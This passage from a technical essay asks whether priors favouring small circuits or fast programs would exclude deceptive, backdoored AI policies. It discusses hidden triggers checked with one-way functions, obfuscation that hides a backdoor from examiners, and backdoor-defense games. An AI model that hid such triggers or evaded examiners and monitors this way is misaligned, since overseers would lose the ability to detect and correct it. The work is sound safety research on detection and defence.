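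Hubinger notes that the circuit's search is in a sense aimed at the right thing, a policy that works. But the circuit uses whichever search takes the smallest circuit to implement, and that search need not select the smallest policy. It might select the simplest one, for example. The pressure that keeps the outer circuit small therefore doesn't automatically apply to whatever the circuit finds, a problem he calls "forwarding the guarantee."

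### Is the premise true?

Steps 3 and 4 are sound, but they contribute very little to the conclusion. As one reader commented under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the proof never uses any property of deception. It would be just as valid with "polite" in place of "deceptive". The proof doesn't use the assumption about search either. It shows that some collection of tasks has a smallest circuit that is deceptive on one of them if and only if some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit. One direction is trivial, because a single task is a collection of one. So the proof shows that two open questions are equivalent, without answering either. Hubinger agreed that the result could be more general, but replied that the story about search is meant to make the assumptions plausible.

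Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, doubted the assumption in step 1. He argued that we use machine learning to recognise images because we can't write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if we could find it. Any process that removes the extra computation needed for deception should also replace the search with its result. In the extreme case, the circuit could be a lookup table of what to do in each situation.

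Hubinger answered that a table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm stays roughly the same size however many tasks it has to handle. If a learner takes ten million gates and a table takes a thousand gates per task, the learner is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he would be surprised if anything did much better than gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. Shah agreed that a plain table would not be the smallest circuit for a large enough set of inputs, but he expected the smallest to be a combination of very good shortcuts, not a general search.

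Neither of them has a proof, but for short inputs the table must be smaller than the search. Every function from n bits to one bit has a circuit of roughly 2^n/n gates. For 20-bit inputs that is about 52,000 gates, so a smallest circuit can't contain a search that needs more gates than that. For 1,000-bit inputs the limit is far larger than any search anyone could run, so the question remains open.

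Replacing the search with its result wouldn't necessarily help either. If the search finds a deceptive policy on T_bad, a circuit that stores this policy is just as deceptive. The smallest circuit could store a different policy only if that policy is also good enough and takes no more gates.

In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked whether searching for small circuits itself causes the deception. In Hubinger's example, the cause is an unsafe search inside the circuit. If searching for small circuits were safe and worked as well as other kinds of search, the circuit could use it internally too. Christiano imagines a human evaluating a forecast who knows that an unsafe search found the model behind it. If this person understands why the safe search is better, they will trust a forecast from a safely found model more,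 and training on their judgements will push the circuit towards searching safely. He thought it totally unclear whether this would work, but plausible enough that the counterexample shouldn't discourage people from penalising computation.

Ordinary training also differs from minimising circuit size. The designers of a neural network choose its size in advance, and training then adjusts its parameters. Christiano thought his question mattered little in itself, because nearly all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. For example, many networks use the same parameters in many places, which shortens their description, but a circuit needs a separate set of gates for each use.

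### Could anyone find the smallest circuit?

Even if the smallest circuits were always honest, someone would still have to find them. The standard version of this task is the minimum circuit size problem. Its input is a number s and a table of a function's one-bit outputs on all possible n-bit inputs, so the table is N = 2^n bits long. The question is whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. The problem is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed circuit against the whole table in time polynomial in N.

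Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Volkovich (2023) report in *Mutual Empowerment between Circuit Obfuscation and Circuit Minimization* that it was still unknown whether circuit minimization is NP-hard. But earlier researchers had shown that an efficient algorithm with access to a solver for it could invert any candidate one-way function on average. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm solves circuit minimization.

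A one-way function lets us generate tables that look random but have small circuits. We can use a short seed to build a function that is efficient to compute at any input but that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. The table of a truly random function almost always needs nearly the maximum number of gates. For a function of 20 input bits, the table has about a million entries, and a random one needs around 52,000 gates. Anyone who could work out the size of the smallest circuit could therefore tell the two kinds of table apart.

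Impagliazzo and colleagues also show that a solver would make an almost perfect detector. Suppose an examiner has the solver, a sampler for honest programs and a sampler for deceptive ones. Let F(0, r) be the program that the honest sampler draws with random bits r, and let F(1, r) be the one that the deceptive sampler draws with r. Given a program x, the examiner can use the solver to efficiently pick an almost uniformly random pair (b, r) with F(b, r) = x. The value of b then shows which sampler x came from. For any number K, the method's advantage is within 1/K of the best possible with unlimited time, and its running time is polynomial in K and the sizes of the samplers. No program is both honest and deceptive, so the best possible advantage is 1, and setting K = 100 gives at least 0.99.

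If efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, an efficient solver for the minimum circuit size problem would also give an efficient randomized test for satisfiability, and therefore efficient randomized algorithms for all of NP. The test obfuscates a formula φ and an unsatisfiable formula of the same size. If φ is also unsatisfiable, the two formulas behave identically, so an efficient detector can't tell their obfuscated forms apart. If φ is satisfiable, they behave differently, so they share no obfuscated form and the detector separates them.

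### What the theorems say about circuit size

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is mildly hard on random strings. Ren and Santhanam (2021), in *Hardness of KT Characterizes Parallel Cryptography*, tried to prove the same for circuit size and got two results that don't quite meet:

- Suppose that, for some ε > 0, every randomized algorithm that runs for at most 2^(εN) steps gets the circuit size wrong on a certain fraction of random N-bit tables. This fraction may shrink as N grows, but more slowly than 2^(−cN) for any constant c > 0. Then one-way functions exist.
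- Suppose that there is a function that takes exponential time to invert reliably, and that each bit of its output takes only logarithmic time to compute. Then computing circuit size on random tables is exponentially hard in much the same sense.

The proof of the first result follows the one for K^t. The candidate one-way function takes a number s and the description of a circuit with at most s gates, and outputs s and the circuit's table. Anyone who can invert it can find the smallest circuit for a table by trying each s in turn. This proof loses more than the one for K^t because nobody knows precisely how many gates a random table needs. A random N-bit string has a K^t within O(log N) bits of N, but for circuits the uncertainty is of order N·log log N/log N bits. For a table of a million entries, ignoring constants, the uncertainty is about 20 bits for K^t and over 200,000 for circuits.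 The loss in the proof is exponential in this uncertainty, so the first result has to assume exponential hardness.

Ren and Santhanam did prove an exact equivalence for a close relative called KT complexity. A string's KT complexity is the smallest possible sum of a program's length and running time, where the program only has to output any one requested bit of the string. Computing KT is mildly hard on random strings if and only if there are one-way functions in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

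For circuit size itself, an exact equivalence holds on other distributions of tables. Ilango and colleagues consider "local" samplers, which can compute any single entry of a table quickly without computing the rest. One-way functions exist if and only if, for every δ > 0, there is a distribution of N-entry tables with two properties. Its sampler computes each entry within N^δ steps, and no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than a coin flip at telling tables with circuits of at most N^δ gates from tables that need nearly N/log N. With δ = 1/2 and a million entries, the algorithm would have to tell tables that need at most about 1,000 gates from tables that need about 50,000. So if one-way functions exist, even estimating the smallest circuit's size very roughly can be infeasible.

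The harder half of the proof shows that a local sampler rarely produces any particular table that needs a large circuit. The proof fixes such a table and reveals the sampler's random bits a few at a time. If a majority vote over the unrevealed bits gives every entry correctly, a small circuit can carry out the vote, so the table has a small circuit. Otherwise some entry is wrong with probability at least 1/3, and revealing the bits it depends on multiplies the table's probability by at most 2/3. For a table that needs a large circuit, this step repeats many times, and after 100 rounds the table's probability is below 3 in 10^18. An efficient algorithm that inverts one-way functions could estimate these probabilities and use them to distinguish tables with small circuits from the others.

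An examiner usually has a circuit rather than its complete truth table, since the table for even a 100-bit input is far too long to write down. Finding the smallest equivalent of a given circuit is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, because the smallest circuit for a formula is the constant 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Christiano's version, in which only some inputs count, corresponds to a table with gaps. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the minimum circuit size problem for such tables is NP-hard under randomized reductions.

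People would therefore have to use circuits that are small but not the smallest, and a guarantee about the smallest circuit wouldn't cover these. Comparing an input with a stored 128-bit trigger takes only 127 gates if negations are free. If the smallest circuit for a job has a million gates and a search finds one that is 1 per cent larger, the extra 10,000 gates could hold more than 70 such comparisons.

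### The smallest circuit as an obfuscated program

Choosing the smallest circuit that behaves the same on the scored inputs can remove a trigger, but not if the circuit must behave the same on every input. Minimisation under that stricter condition obfuscates the circuit instead. Barak and colleagues observed in 2001 that replacing each circuit with the first one, in some fixed order, that has the same size and behaviour gives the inefficient but perfect indistinguishability obfuscator mentioned earlier. Even an examiner with unlimited time can't tell which circuit the result came from.

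Here is a tiny example. The function outputs 1 when exactly one of the bits a and b is 1. Two people might build it differently:

- (a or b) and not (a and b);
- (a and not b) or (b and not a).

Each circuit has three gates, if we count "and" and "or" but not "not", and no circuit with two gates computes the function. Now list each circuit's gates in the order in which it computes them, and sort the lists as in a dictionary, with "and" before "or" and plain inputs before negated ones. The first three-gate circuit for the function is

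not (a and b) and not (not a and not b).

Both circuits turn into this one. Its gates correspond to "not both and not neither", but the first builder was thinking "at least one but not both" and the second "one without the other".

Canonical minimisation also covers circuits of different sizes. It picks the smallest circuit for the function and uses the fixed order only to break ties. The result depends only on the function, so it keeps no trace of how the original circuit was built. One circuit might misbehave on a certain date because of a crude date check, and another because it contains a planner that has been waiting for that date. If the two give the same outputs on all inputs, canonical minimisation turns them into the same circuit. An examiner who thinks a program's goal depends on its internal workings could not tell from that circuit which of the two it came from.

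Replacing a program with its smallest equivalent circuit preserves its behaviour and can make that behaviour much easier to read. Suppose that P_y outputs 1 when it pursues the other goal and 0 otherwise, and that it has exactly one trigger, s. The original text contains y = G(s) but not s itself. Since P_y only tests whether x equals s, its smallest circuit compares the n bits of x with those of s, using n − 1 gates and reading each input bit once. An examiner can recover s by working backwards from the output gate. An efficient minimiser would therefore break the generator G, so none exists if G is secure.

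The smallest circuit for a more complicated function may be very hard to read. Engineers often keep the parts of a design separate so that other people can follow it, but this uses extra gates whenever two parts could share some of their work. In the smallest circuit, parts must share work wherever that saves a gate, so a single gate may serve several unrelated purposes.

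## Would a prior that favours fast programs exclude deception?

Every gate in a circuit counts towards its size, even if it doesn't affect the output for a particular input. A program can skip instructions it doesn't need, so the instructions for a concealed goal make it longer but take no time until a trigger arrives. However, a deceptive program may have to spend time on every input deciding whether to keep cooperating. A prior that favours fast programs would penalise this step, so some researchers hope it would favour honest programs.

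### Levin complexity and the speed prior

Levin complexity charges a program for both length and time. For a string x, it is

min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) }

over all programs p that output x, where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. A 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps costs 110 bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program, so storing a b-bit number costs about as much as trying all 2^b possibilities on every run.

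Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, built a probability distribution on the same idea. He had already described it in a longer report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), starting from the postulate that everything that takes more than t steps to compute should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. His construction runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. A program finishes in phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t(p, x) is at most i. The first phase in which any program outputs x is therefore the Levin complexity of x, rounded up. The speed prior gives phase i a weight of 2^−i, and gives each program that outputs x in that phase a weight of 2^−|p|:

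S(x) = Σᵢ 2^−i · Σ 2^−|p|,

where the inner sum covers the programs that output x in phase i.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, this equals

Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

over all programs that output x. Length counts twice, because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also has less weight within each phase. Saving one bit therefore makes up for a fourfold slowdown. They proposed a variant that matches Levin complexity exactly:

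S′(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x).

The 100-bit program above contributes 2^−110 to S′ but only about 2^−210 to S.

Under both priors, much slower programs have negligible weight as n grows. Suppose that a program p outputs the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps. Under S′, all the programs that need at least g(n) steps together have at most 2^|p| · f(n)/g(n) times the weight of those that need at most f(n). This ratio goes to zero if g grows faster than f. But if a deceptive program always takes 0.1 per cent longer than an honest one, their running times grow at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't reduce the deceptive program's share.

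### Prediction and computing time

Filan and colleagues also proved how well the priors predict a sequence one bit at a time. Suppose that the sequence comes from a distribution whose probabilities an efficient algorithm can estimate to within a constant factor. Let L be the expected loss, over n bits, of a predictor that knows this distribution, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each bit. A predictor based on S′ then loses at most

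2D + 2√(L·D)

more, where D grows no faster than log n. If the sequence is deterministic, L is zero and the predictor makes only O(log n) errors. Schmidhuber's S does as well on deterministic sequences. For random ones the question is open, because counting length twice squares the probabilities in the proof.

These bounds limit how many errors a predictor makes, but not when it makes them. A predictor could satisfy the bounds and still make a few errors when they would do the most harm.

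Neither prior can be computed efficiently, even approximately. Suppose an efficient algorithm approximated one of them. We could then build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which the algorithm assigns lower probability. This sequence would also be efficient to compute, so a predictor using the algorithm should make only O(log n) errors on it. But the predictor would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction.

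Pseudorandom generators give a more natural example. Suppose a generator's code and seed together take 1,128 bits, and it outputs a million bits within 2^40 steps. A predictor based on S′ would make at most about 1,600 errors on this output. If the generator is secure, an efficient predictor would make about 500,000 errors, no better than random guessing.

Schmidhuber intended the speed prior as a distribution over possible universes. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he used it to predict that a short, fast pseudorandom generator produces apparently random events such as beta decay, and he thought this generator might not be very hard to find. If the generator were cryptographically secure, no efficient observer could tell its output from real randomness.

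### Why speed might count against deception

A 2022 forum post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, compares an honest program with two kinds of deceptive program.

| Program | What it does on each run | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Pursues the intended goal, which it has stored | Medium | Shortest |
| Deceptive, reasoning afresh | Starts from a simple goal of its own, then works out that it should cooperate and what its trainers want | Shortest | Longest |
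| Deceptive, with a built-in check | Checks for a trigger, then pursues one goal or the other | Slightly longer than honest | Slightly longer than honest |

The program with the built-in check is slightly longer and slower than the honest one. The one that reasons afresh is shorter than the honest program but slower, so the comparison depends on how the prior weighs extra steps against extra bits. The post argues that storing a fact is usually penalised less than working it out again, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before finding the right one. Its evidence is from computer chess, where making up for a few years of improvement in programmers' heuristics takes an exponential increase in computing power.

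Under Levin complexity, this argument needs a very large difference in speed. If the honest program is b bits longer and the deceptive one takes r times as long, the honest one costs less only if

r > 2^b.

For b = 10, the deceptive program would have to take more than 1,000 times as long, or more than a million times as long under Schmidhuber's original prior, which counts length twice. A blind search through all possible goals might be that slow, but a program that understands its situation could work out what its trainers want much faster.

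The honest program could also be shorter than the comparison assumes if it infers what its trainers want instead of storing it, as Hubinger's corrigibly aligned model does. It would then do much of the same reasoning as the deceptive program, and their running times would differ mainly because the deceptive program also has to decide whether to cooperate.

### How much extra thinking does deception take?

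Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning. A deceptive model has to work out that doing well in training serves its own goal, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. It may also try to undermine its trainers before then, for example by putting backdoors into code it writes, and avoiding detection takes further effort.

He thinks the first kind is probably easy for a capable model. The second could be much harder if people are watching closely and setting traps. He compares it to deciding whether to start a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into revealing themselves. Lying also takes more effort than honesty, because a liar has to invent a consistent story while an honest person can simply remember what happened. But a model that is much more capable than its examiners may find all this easy.

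Carlsmith offers a rough calculation for a network that takes up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If deciding to cooperate takes ten of them, it uses 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He assumes that a simpler goal saves at most a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001 per cent. He thinks the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity because it is the larger percentage, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

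Levin complexity gives the opposite answer. Taking 0.1 per cent longer adds only log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits, so saving even one bit of program length would make almost 700 times as much difference. We can't settle the matter from the two percentages unless we know how training trades parameters against time, and there is no reason to expect it to weigh them as Levin complexity does. Carlsmith also thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter, because choices such as when to stop training may make more difference.

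### Applying time pressure in practice

Most neural networks run a fixed number of layers, so finishing early has no advantage. Extra reasoning doesn't slow a network down if it uses capacity that the task leaves idle or runs in parallel with the useful work. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests letting a network run repeatedly on each input, starting with a low limit on the number of runs and raising it only until the network performs well. A deceptive program has to do the honest program's work and also reason about deception, so the honest program should fit under the limit first.

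This works only if the limit rises in small enough steps. Going from ten runs to eleven adds 10 per cent more time, which is more than enough for reasoning that takes 0.1 per cent. A second problem is that the hardest inputs determine the limit, so a program has spare time on easy ones. Penalising average running time would avoid this, because extra steps on easy inputs would then be penalised too.

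Memory weakens the pressure further. A program that retains information between runs can decide once that it should cooperate, store the conclusion, and skip the reasoning in later runs. A network might also store the conclusion in its parameters. But Carlsmith points out that this takes up space, and that training might keep the useful conclusion, "do well in training", and remove the goal that led to it.

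Strong pressure towards speed may also make programs worse at their jobs. Hubinger's objection, which the 2022 post quotes, relies on double descent. As networks get larger, performance on new data first improves, then worsens until they are just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then improves again. If size is a reasonable stand-in for running time, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one at the worst point. According to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of his argument, he concludes that favouring models that use less computation would not be competitive. The 2022 post suggests that moderate pressure would do little harm, and notes that developers with a fixed computing budget already have a reason to apply it.

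### Fast learners and slow policies

Hubinger's argument that the smallest circuit might contain an unsafe search also applies to a prior that favours fast programs, because a fast search doesn't necessarily find a fast policy.

For example, suppose a program spends 10^9 steps finding a policy and 10^6 steps running it. If the policy spends another 10^5 steps on deceptive reasoning, it becomes 10 per cent slower, but the whole program becomes only about 0.01 per cent slower. This adds about 0.00014 bits to the program's Levin complexity. A slightly faster search would reduce the complexity by much more, even if it found slower policies.

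To penalise the policy directly, trainers would have to measure its running time separately from that of the search. This may be difficult in a neural network, which may have no clear point where the search ends and the policy starts running.

### Penalising machinery that training never uses

Another approach, from the forum post *Training Trace Priors*, is to record the output of every gate in a circuit on the training inputs and penalise circuits with gates that almost always output the same value. The idea is that the machinery for a concealed goal never becomes active in training, because otherwise trainers would notice the bad behaviour and reject the circuit.

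The simplest version favours gates that output 0 and 1 equally often, which also penalises useful parts that are rarely needed. If most training images show cats, a separate part for recognising dogs will usually be inactive. The post suggests a milder rule: each gate must output each value at least q times during training. If q is 100 and there are a million images, a part that becomes active on one image in 5,000 passes, because it is active 200 times.

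This rule would reject both honest and deceptive versions of P_y, as would choosing the smallest circuit, because the gate that computes whether G(x) = y outputs 0 throughout training.

The main objection is that a program can move the computation that would reveal its deception from one part of the network to another. One commenter described a network with two copies of every part. On each input, it picks one copy at random to do the work, while the other produces the opposite values, so every part is active exactly half the time. The post's author replied that doubling the size of a network is easy to penalise, and was more worried about circuits that act as interpreters. These circuits consist of repeated units that each carry out one step of a program written in some internal language. If the program contains a loop that runs for longer on some inputs than on others, the check for a trigger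 happens in different units on different inputs. No particular gate then looks suspicious, even if nobody designed the circuit to hide anything. Looking at pairs of gates would detect the mirrored copies but not the interpreter.

Another commenter questioned whether deceptive behaviour needs machinery that goes unused in training. A network trained only on sums of single digits may use the same algorithm to add 10 and 2 correctly. Similarly, an algorithm that was active throughout training might behave deceptively on a new kind of input. The post's author thinks the priors in their current form provide only a few bits of pressure against deception.

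Obfuscation gives a more general reason to doubt that a prior favouring fast programs would exclude deception. The penalty is efficient to compute, so if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, it can't separate obfuscated deceptive versions of P_y from obfuscated honest programs. It could still favour an unobfuscated honest circuit.

### The price of a cryptographic check

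A one-way function is cheap to evaluate but hard to invert, so a program can check for a trigger at very little cost while an examiner can't feasibly find one. Suppose that P_y needs 10^5 operations to compute G(x) and compare it with y, and that the rest of the program takes 10^12 operations. The check adds

log₂(1 + 10^5/10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^−7 bits

to the program's cost under Levin complexity, which reduces its weight by one part in ten million. An examiner who tried all 2^128 possible seeds would need about 3 × 10^43 operations.

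Longer seeds make this difference larger. If doubling the seed to 256 bits makes the check four times as slow, the check still adds less than a millionth of a bit to the program's penalty, but the number of seeds to try is squared. Even performing the check a million times in one run would make the program take only 10 per cent longer, which adds 0.14 bits.

The check's code adds much more to the program's Levin complexity than its running time does. Even if the program already contained a suitable function and needed only 30 extra bits to use it, those bits would add about 200 million times as much as running the check once. So a prior based on Levin complexity penalises the check barely more than one that favours short programs and ignores speed.

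If the penalty were instead proportional to running time, at λ bits per operation, the check would add 10^5 · λ bits however long the rest of the program takes. Setting λ to 10^−4 makes this 10 bits, which divides the program's weight by about 1,000. But the rest of the program then adds 100 million bits, and it becomes worthwhile to store an extra bit whenever doing so saves more than 10,000 operations per run. This would favour programs that consist largely of stored answers, which may be useless on new inputs. If λ is small enough for the penalty on the whole running time to be 1,000 bits, the check adds only 0.0001 bits.

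If we could always pick the program the prior favours most, even a penalty of 10^−7 bits would be enough to exclude an unnecessary check. Choosing the shortest program or the smallest circuit would also exclude it. But picking the most favoured program would not exclude a deceptive program whose concealed goal makes it shorter overall.

### Can anyone find the best program?

Schmidhuber's procedure of running all programs in phases finds every string with a Levin complexity of at most k within about 2^(k+1) steps. At a billion steps a second, this takes about 37 minutes for k = 40, 73 years for k = 60, and 80 trillion years for k = 100. Levin complexity adds about 40 bits to the length of a program that runs for 10^12 steps.

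A theorem that Liu and Pass proved in 2021 limits how much a cleverer method could help. They consider the problem of deciding whether the Levin complexity of a random string is at most a given number, and they get different results for two kinds of algorithm:

- If the algorithm may sometimes be wrong, the problem is mildly hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist.
- If the algorithm may answer "don't know" on a small fraction of strings but must not otherwise err, the problem is hard if and only if EXP ≠ BPP.

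EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and BPP is the class that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve with a small chance of error on each input. Few researchers doubt that they differ, but nobody has proved it. In the second result, "must not err" also allows a small chance of error from the algorithm's own random choices. The main form of the first result concerns hardness and the security of one-way functions at infinitely many input lengths, but Liu and Pass also prove a version for all sufficiently large lengths.

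The first result is harder to prove than the corresponding one for K^t because Levin complexity doesn't limit the running time in advance. The best program for an n-bit string might have n/10 bits and take 2^(n/10) steps, which gives the string a Levin complexity of only n/5. The candidate one-way function can't run such a program to the end because that would take exponential time.

Liu and Pass solve this problem by showing that such strings are rare. As with K^t, every n-bit string has a Levin complexity of at most n + c for some constant c. If the best program takes more than 2^c/ε steps, it has at most n − log₂(1/ε) bits, and programs this short can output only a fraction ε of all n-bit strings. If c = 10, for example, the best program takes at most about a billion steps for all but one string in a million. The one-way function can therefore stop every program after a polynomial number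 of steps, and the rest of the proof is similar to the one for K^t.

The second result uses a generator that may take much longer to run than an ordinary pseudorandom generator. If EXP ≠ BPP, earlier work by Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson provides one that stretches n^ε bits to n bits in about 2^(n^γ) steps, where ε and γ are below 1. Its outputs have a Levin complexity of at most about n^ε + n^γ, well below n, because only the logarithm of the running time counts. On these outputs, an algorithm that must not err has to report low complexity or answer "don't know". On most random strings, it has to report high complexity, so it can distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. As with K^t, this argument fails for an algorithm that may err, because it could be wrong about every output of the generator. Conversely, an exponential-time algorithm can compute Levin complexity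 exactly, so if EXP = BPP, an efficient one can too.

The difference between the two kinds of error is therefore all that separates EXP ≠ BPP from one-way functions secure at infinitely many lengths. Closing this gap would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, one-way functions don't exist, so the version that allows errors is easy. If the gap were closed, the other version would be easy too, which would make EXP equal to BPP. But P = NP also implies that BPP = P, so EXP would equal P, which is known to be false.

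For someone who wants the best program under the prior, the second result means that, unless EXP = BPP, no efficient method can certify the lowest possible cost for nearly all strings without ever being wrong. This needs no cryptographic assumption. If one-way functions exist, the first result rules out efficient methods that are wrong on only a very small fraction of random strings. As with K^t, however, nearly all random strings are almost incompressible, so neither result directly measures how well a heuristic would do on structured data from a real task.

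On some structured data, a heuristic can find only programs that are far worse than the best one. If one-way functions exist, this is true of the million-bit strings mentioned earlier, which have fast programs of about 1,000 bits, though no efficient algorithm can find programs even roughly that short. The Levin complexity of such a string is only slightly more than 1,000, since the logarithm of a fast program's running time is small. By the same measure, the programs that a heuristic finds would nearly always be hundreds of thousands of bits worse.

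The argument for excluding the check relied on choosing the program the prior favours most. If a search returns a program that is even a few hundred bits worse under the prior, that program could contain the check, although being longer than necessary doesn't by itself make a program deceptive.

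## Can deception be caught while the program runs?

Choosing programs by length, size or speed doesn't reliably exclude a hidden check, and an efficient examiner may be unable to find one by reading the code. But a deceptive program does harm only when it receives a trigger, and an examiner who monitors the program as it runs has that input too.

A program that nobody can recognise as deceptive before use may be easy to catch while it runs. Suppose P_y outputs 1 on a trigger (an input that G maps to y) and 0 otherwise, and someone has obfuscated it so well that no efficient examiner can tell its code from an honest program's. The examiner runs it on a million ordinary inputs and gets 0 every time. If it later outputs 1, the new input is almost certainly a trigger, and the examiner can block the action.

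P_y is easy to catch because the honest output is always the same. If the right output varies with the input and the examiner can't check it directly, a bad output may look like a good one.

### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this harder case as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of functions that take n bits and return one bit, such as all the functions that circuits of a certain size can compute.

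1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but the probability that it differs from f on a random input from D must be at most ε.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
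5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting f or rejecting f*.

The defender has the function's code and can run it on more random inputs from D. A defender who guesses wins half the time. If the attacker can't find a function that meets the conditions in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin flip selects f*.

An attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that differ on one input and use either as the original, and the defender could not tell which was which. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x*, because otherwise they could remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. For example, suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. The attacker could let f output 1 on x* and let f* output 1 on some other random string. Whether the defender received f or f*, the function would output 1 on one random string,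 and the input that came with it would almost always be unrelated to that string.

In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first. To change f's output on a random x*, the attacker then nearly always has to switch to the function that marks x*. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1, which almost never happens by chance.

### When an unlimited defender wins

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that output 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it has VC dimension 2. These functions can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points in every way, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

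A class of VC dimension d contains at least 2^d functions. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits, so the functions they compute have a VC dimension of at most ℓ. Short programs therefore form a class of low VC dimension, however complicated their behaviour is.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of at most

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

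where Θ hides a constant factor. So the defender can win with a probability close to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The proof shows that some defender always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that some attacker limits every defender to 1 − (d−1)ε/2, or to 1/2 if that is larger.

The attacker picks d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They give d − 1 of these inputs probability ε each and the last one the remaining probability, then choose a random labelling as f. If the trigger is one of the d − 1 inputs, the attacker changes its label and leaves the others alone. The new labelling is exactly as likely as the old one, so the defender can only guess.

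The defender's strategy is to train new functions on the outputs of the suspect one, which is called distillation, and then let them vote, which is called ensembling:

1. Run the suspect function on a batch of random inputs and record its outputs.
2. Train a new function on this batch, and use it to predict the output on the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh batches.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from what the suspect function actually outputs.

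Suppose that d is 1,000, ε is one in ten million, and each batch has two million inputs. If the suspect function is f*, the probability that a batch contains an input on which f* differs from f is at most 0.2. On average, then, at least four in five batches match f on every input, and the new functions trained on them approximate f even though the defender has never seen it. With the best known prediction method, a function trained on such a batch errs on a random input with probability at most about 1,000/2,000,000, or 0.0005.

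If the defender has received f, the probability that more than half of the predictions are wrong is at most 0.001. If the defender has received f* and x*, the vote can fail only if at least a quarter of the batches contain a difference, or at least a quarter of the predictions are wrong for other reasons. With 2,000 votes, the first event has a probability below 0.00005 and the second at most 0.002. Overall, the defender loses about 0.15 per cent of games. If ε were one in a thousand instead, the attacker's strategy above would limit every defender to winning about 50.05 per cent of games.

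Larger batches would make each prediction more accurate but also be more likely to contain an input on which f and f* differ. The defender therefore uses many medium-sized batches instead of one very large one.

Instead of retraining, the defender can draw a random function h from the class, favoring functions that disagree less often with the suspect one, and reject the input if h disagrees on it. Since f and f* are so similar, starting from either gives nearly the same distribution for h. With a suitable starting distribution over the class, this method does as well as the vote up to a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think it may be more useful in practice, because it needs only one draw and might be approximated by small random changes to a trained network's parameters.

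### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. An efficient defender can replace it with an efficient learning algorithm if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that an efficient algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class, drawn from any distribution of inputs, to find a rule that is very likely to be nearly always right. Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial.

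They also proved that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Under these assumptions, an attacker can choose f and f* that differ only on the trigger x*, and no efficient defender wins noticeably more than half the time, even when given the complete code and the trigger.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this version of the game, because ε is 2^−n and the VC dimension is only polynomial in n. So the difficulty is entirely computational. The honest functions in this attack must also be hard to learn from examples, since otherwise distillation would defeat the attack. Obfuscating P_y therefore isn't enough to prove the theorem, because its honest output never changes and is easy to learn.

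A class can be defendable without being learnable. For example, two random functions usually differ on about half of all inputs, so in a class of 2^n random functions the attacker is very unlikely to find an f* close enough to f. This example is rather artificial, and using it in practice would require access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would give a version that doesn't need one.

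Decision trees are a more natural case in which defending is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count how many different bits the tree checks on the given input and reject if there are too many.

Suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, that ε is below 10^−10, and that the defender rejects a tree if it checks 17 or more bits on the input it is given. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 17 or more with probability at most 2^−17. An honest tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender wrongly rejects it less than 1 per cent of the time. If both f and f* check at most 16 bits on x*, then at least one input in 2^32 reaches the same two leaves as x*, and the trees differ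 on all of these inputs. The attacker isn't allowed to use such an f*, because 2^−32 is more than 10^−10. At least one of the two trees must therefore check 17 or more bits on x*. For a random trigger, f does so less than 1 per cent of the time, so f* does so, and is rejected, more than 99 per cent of the time.

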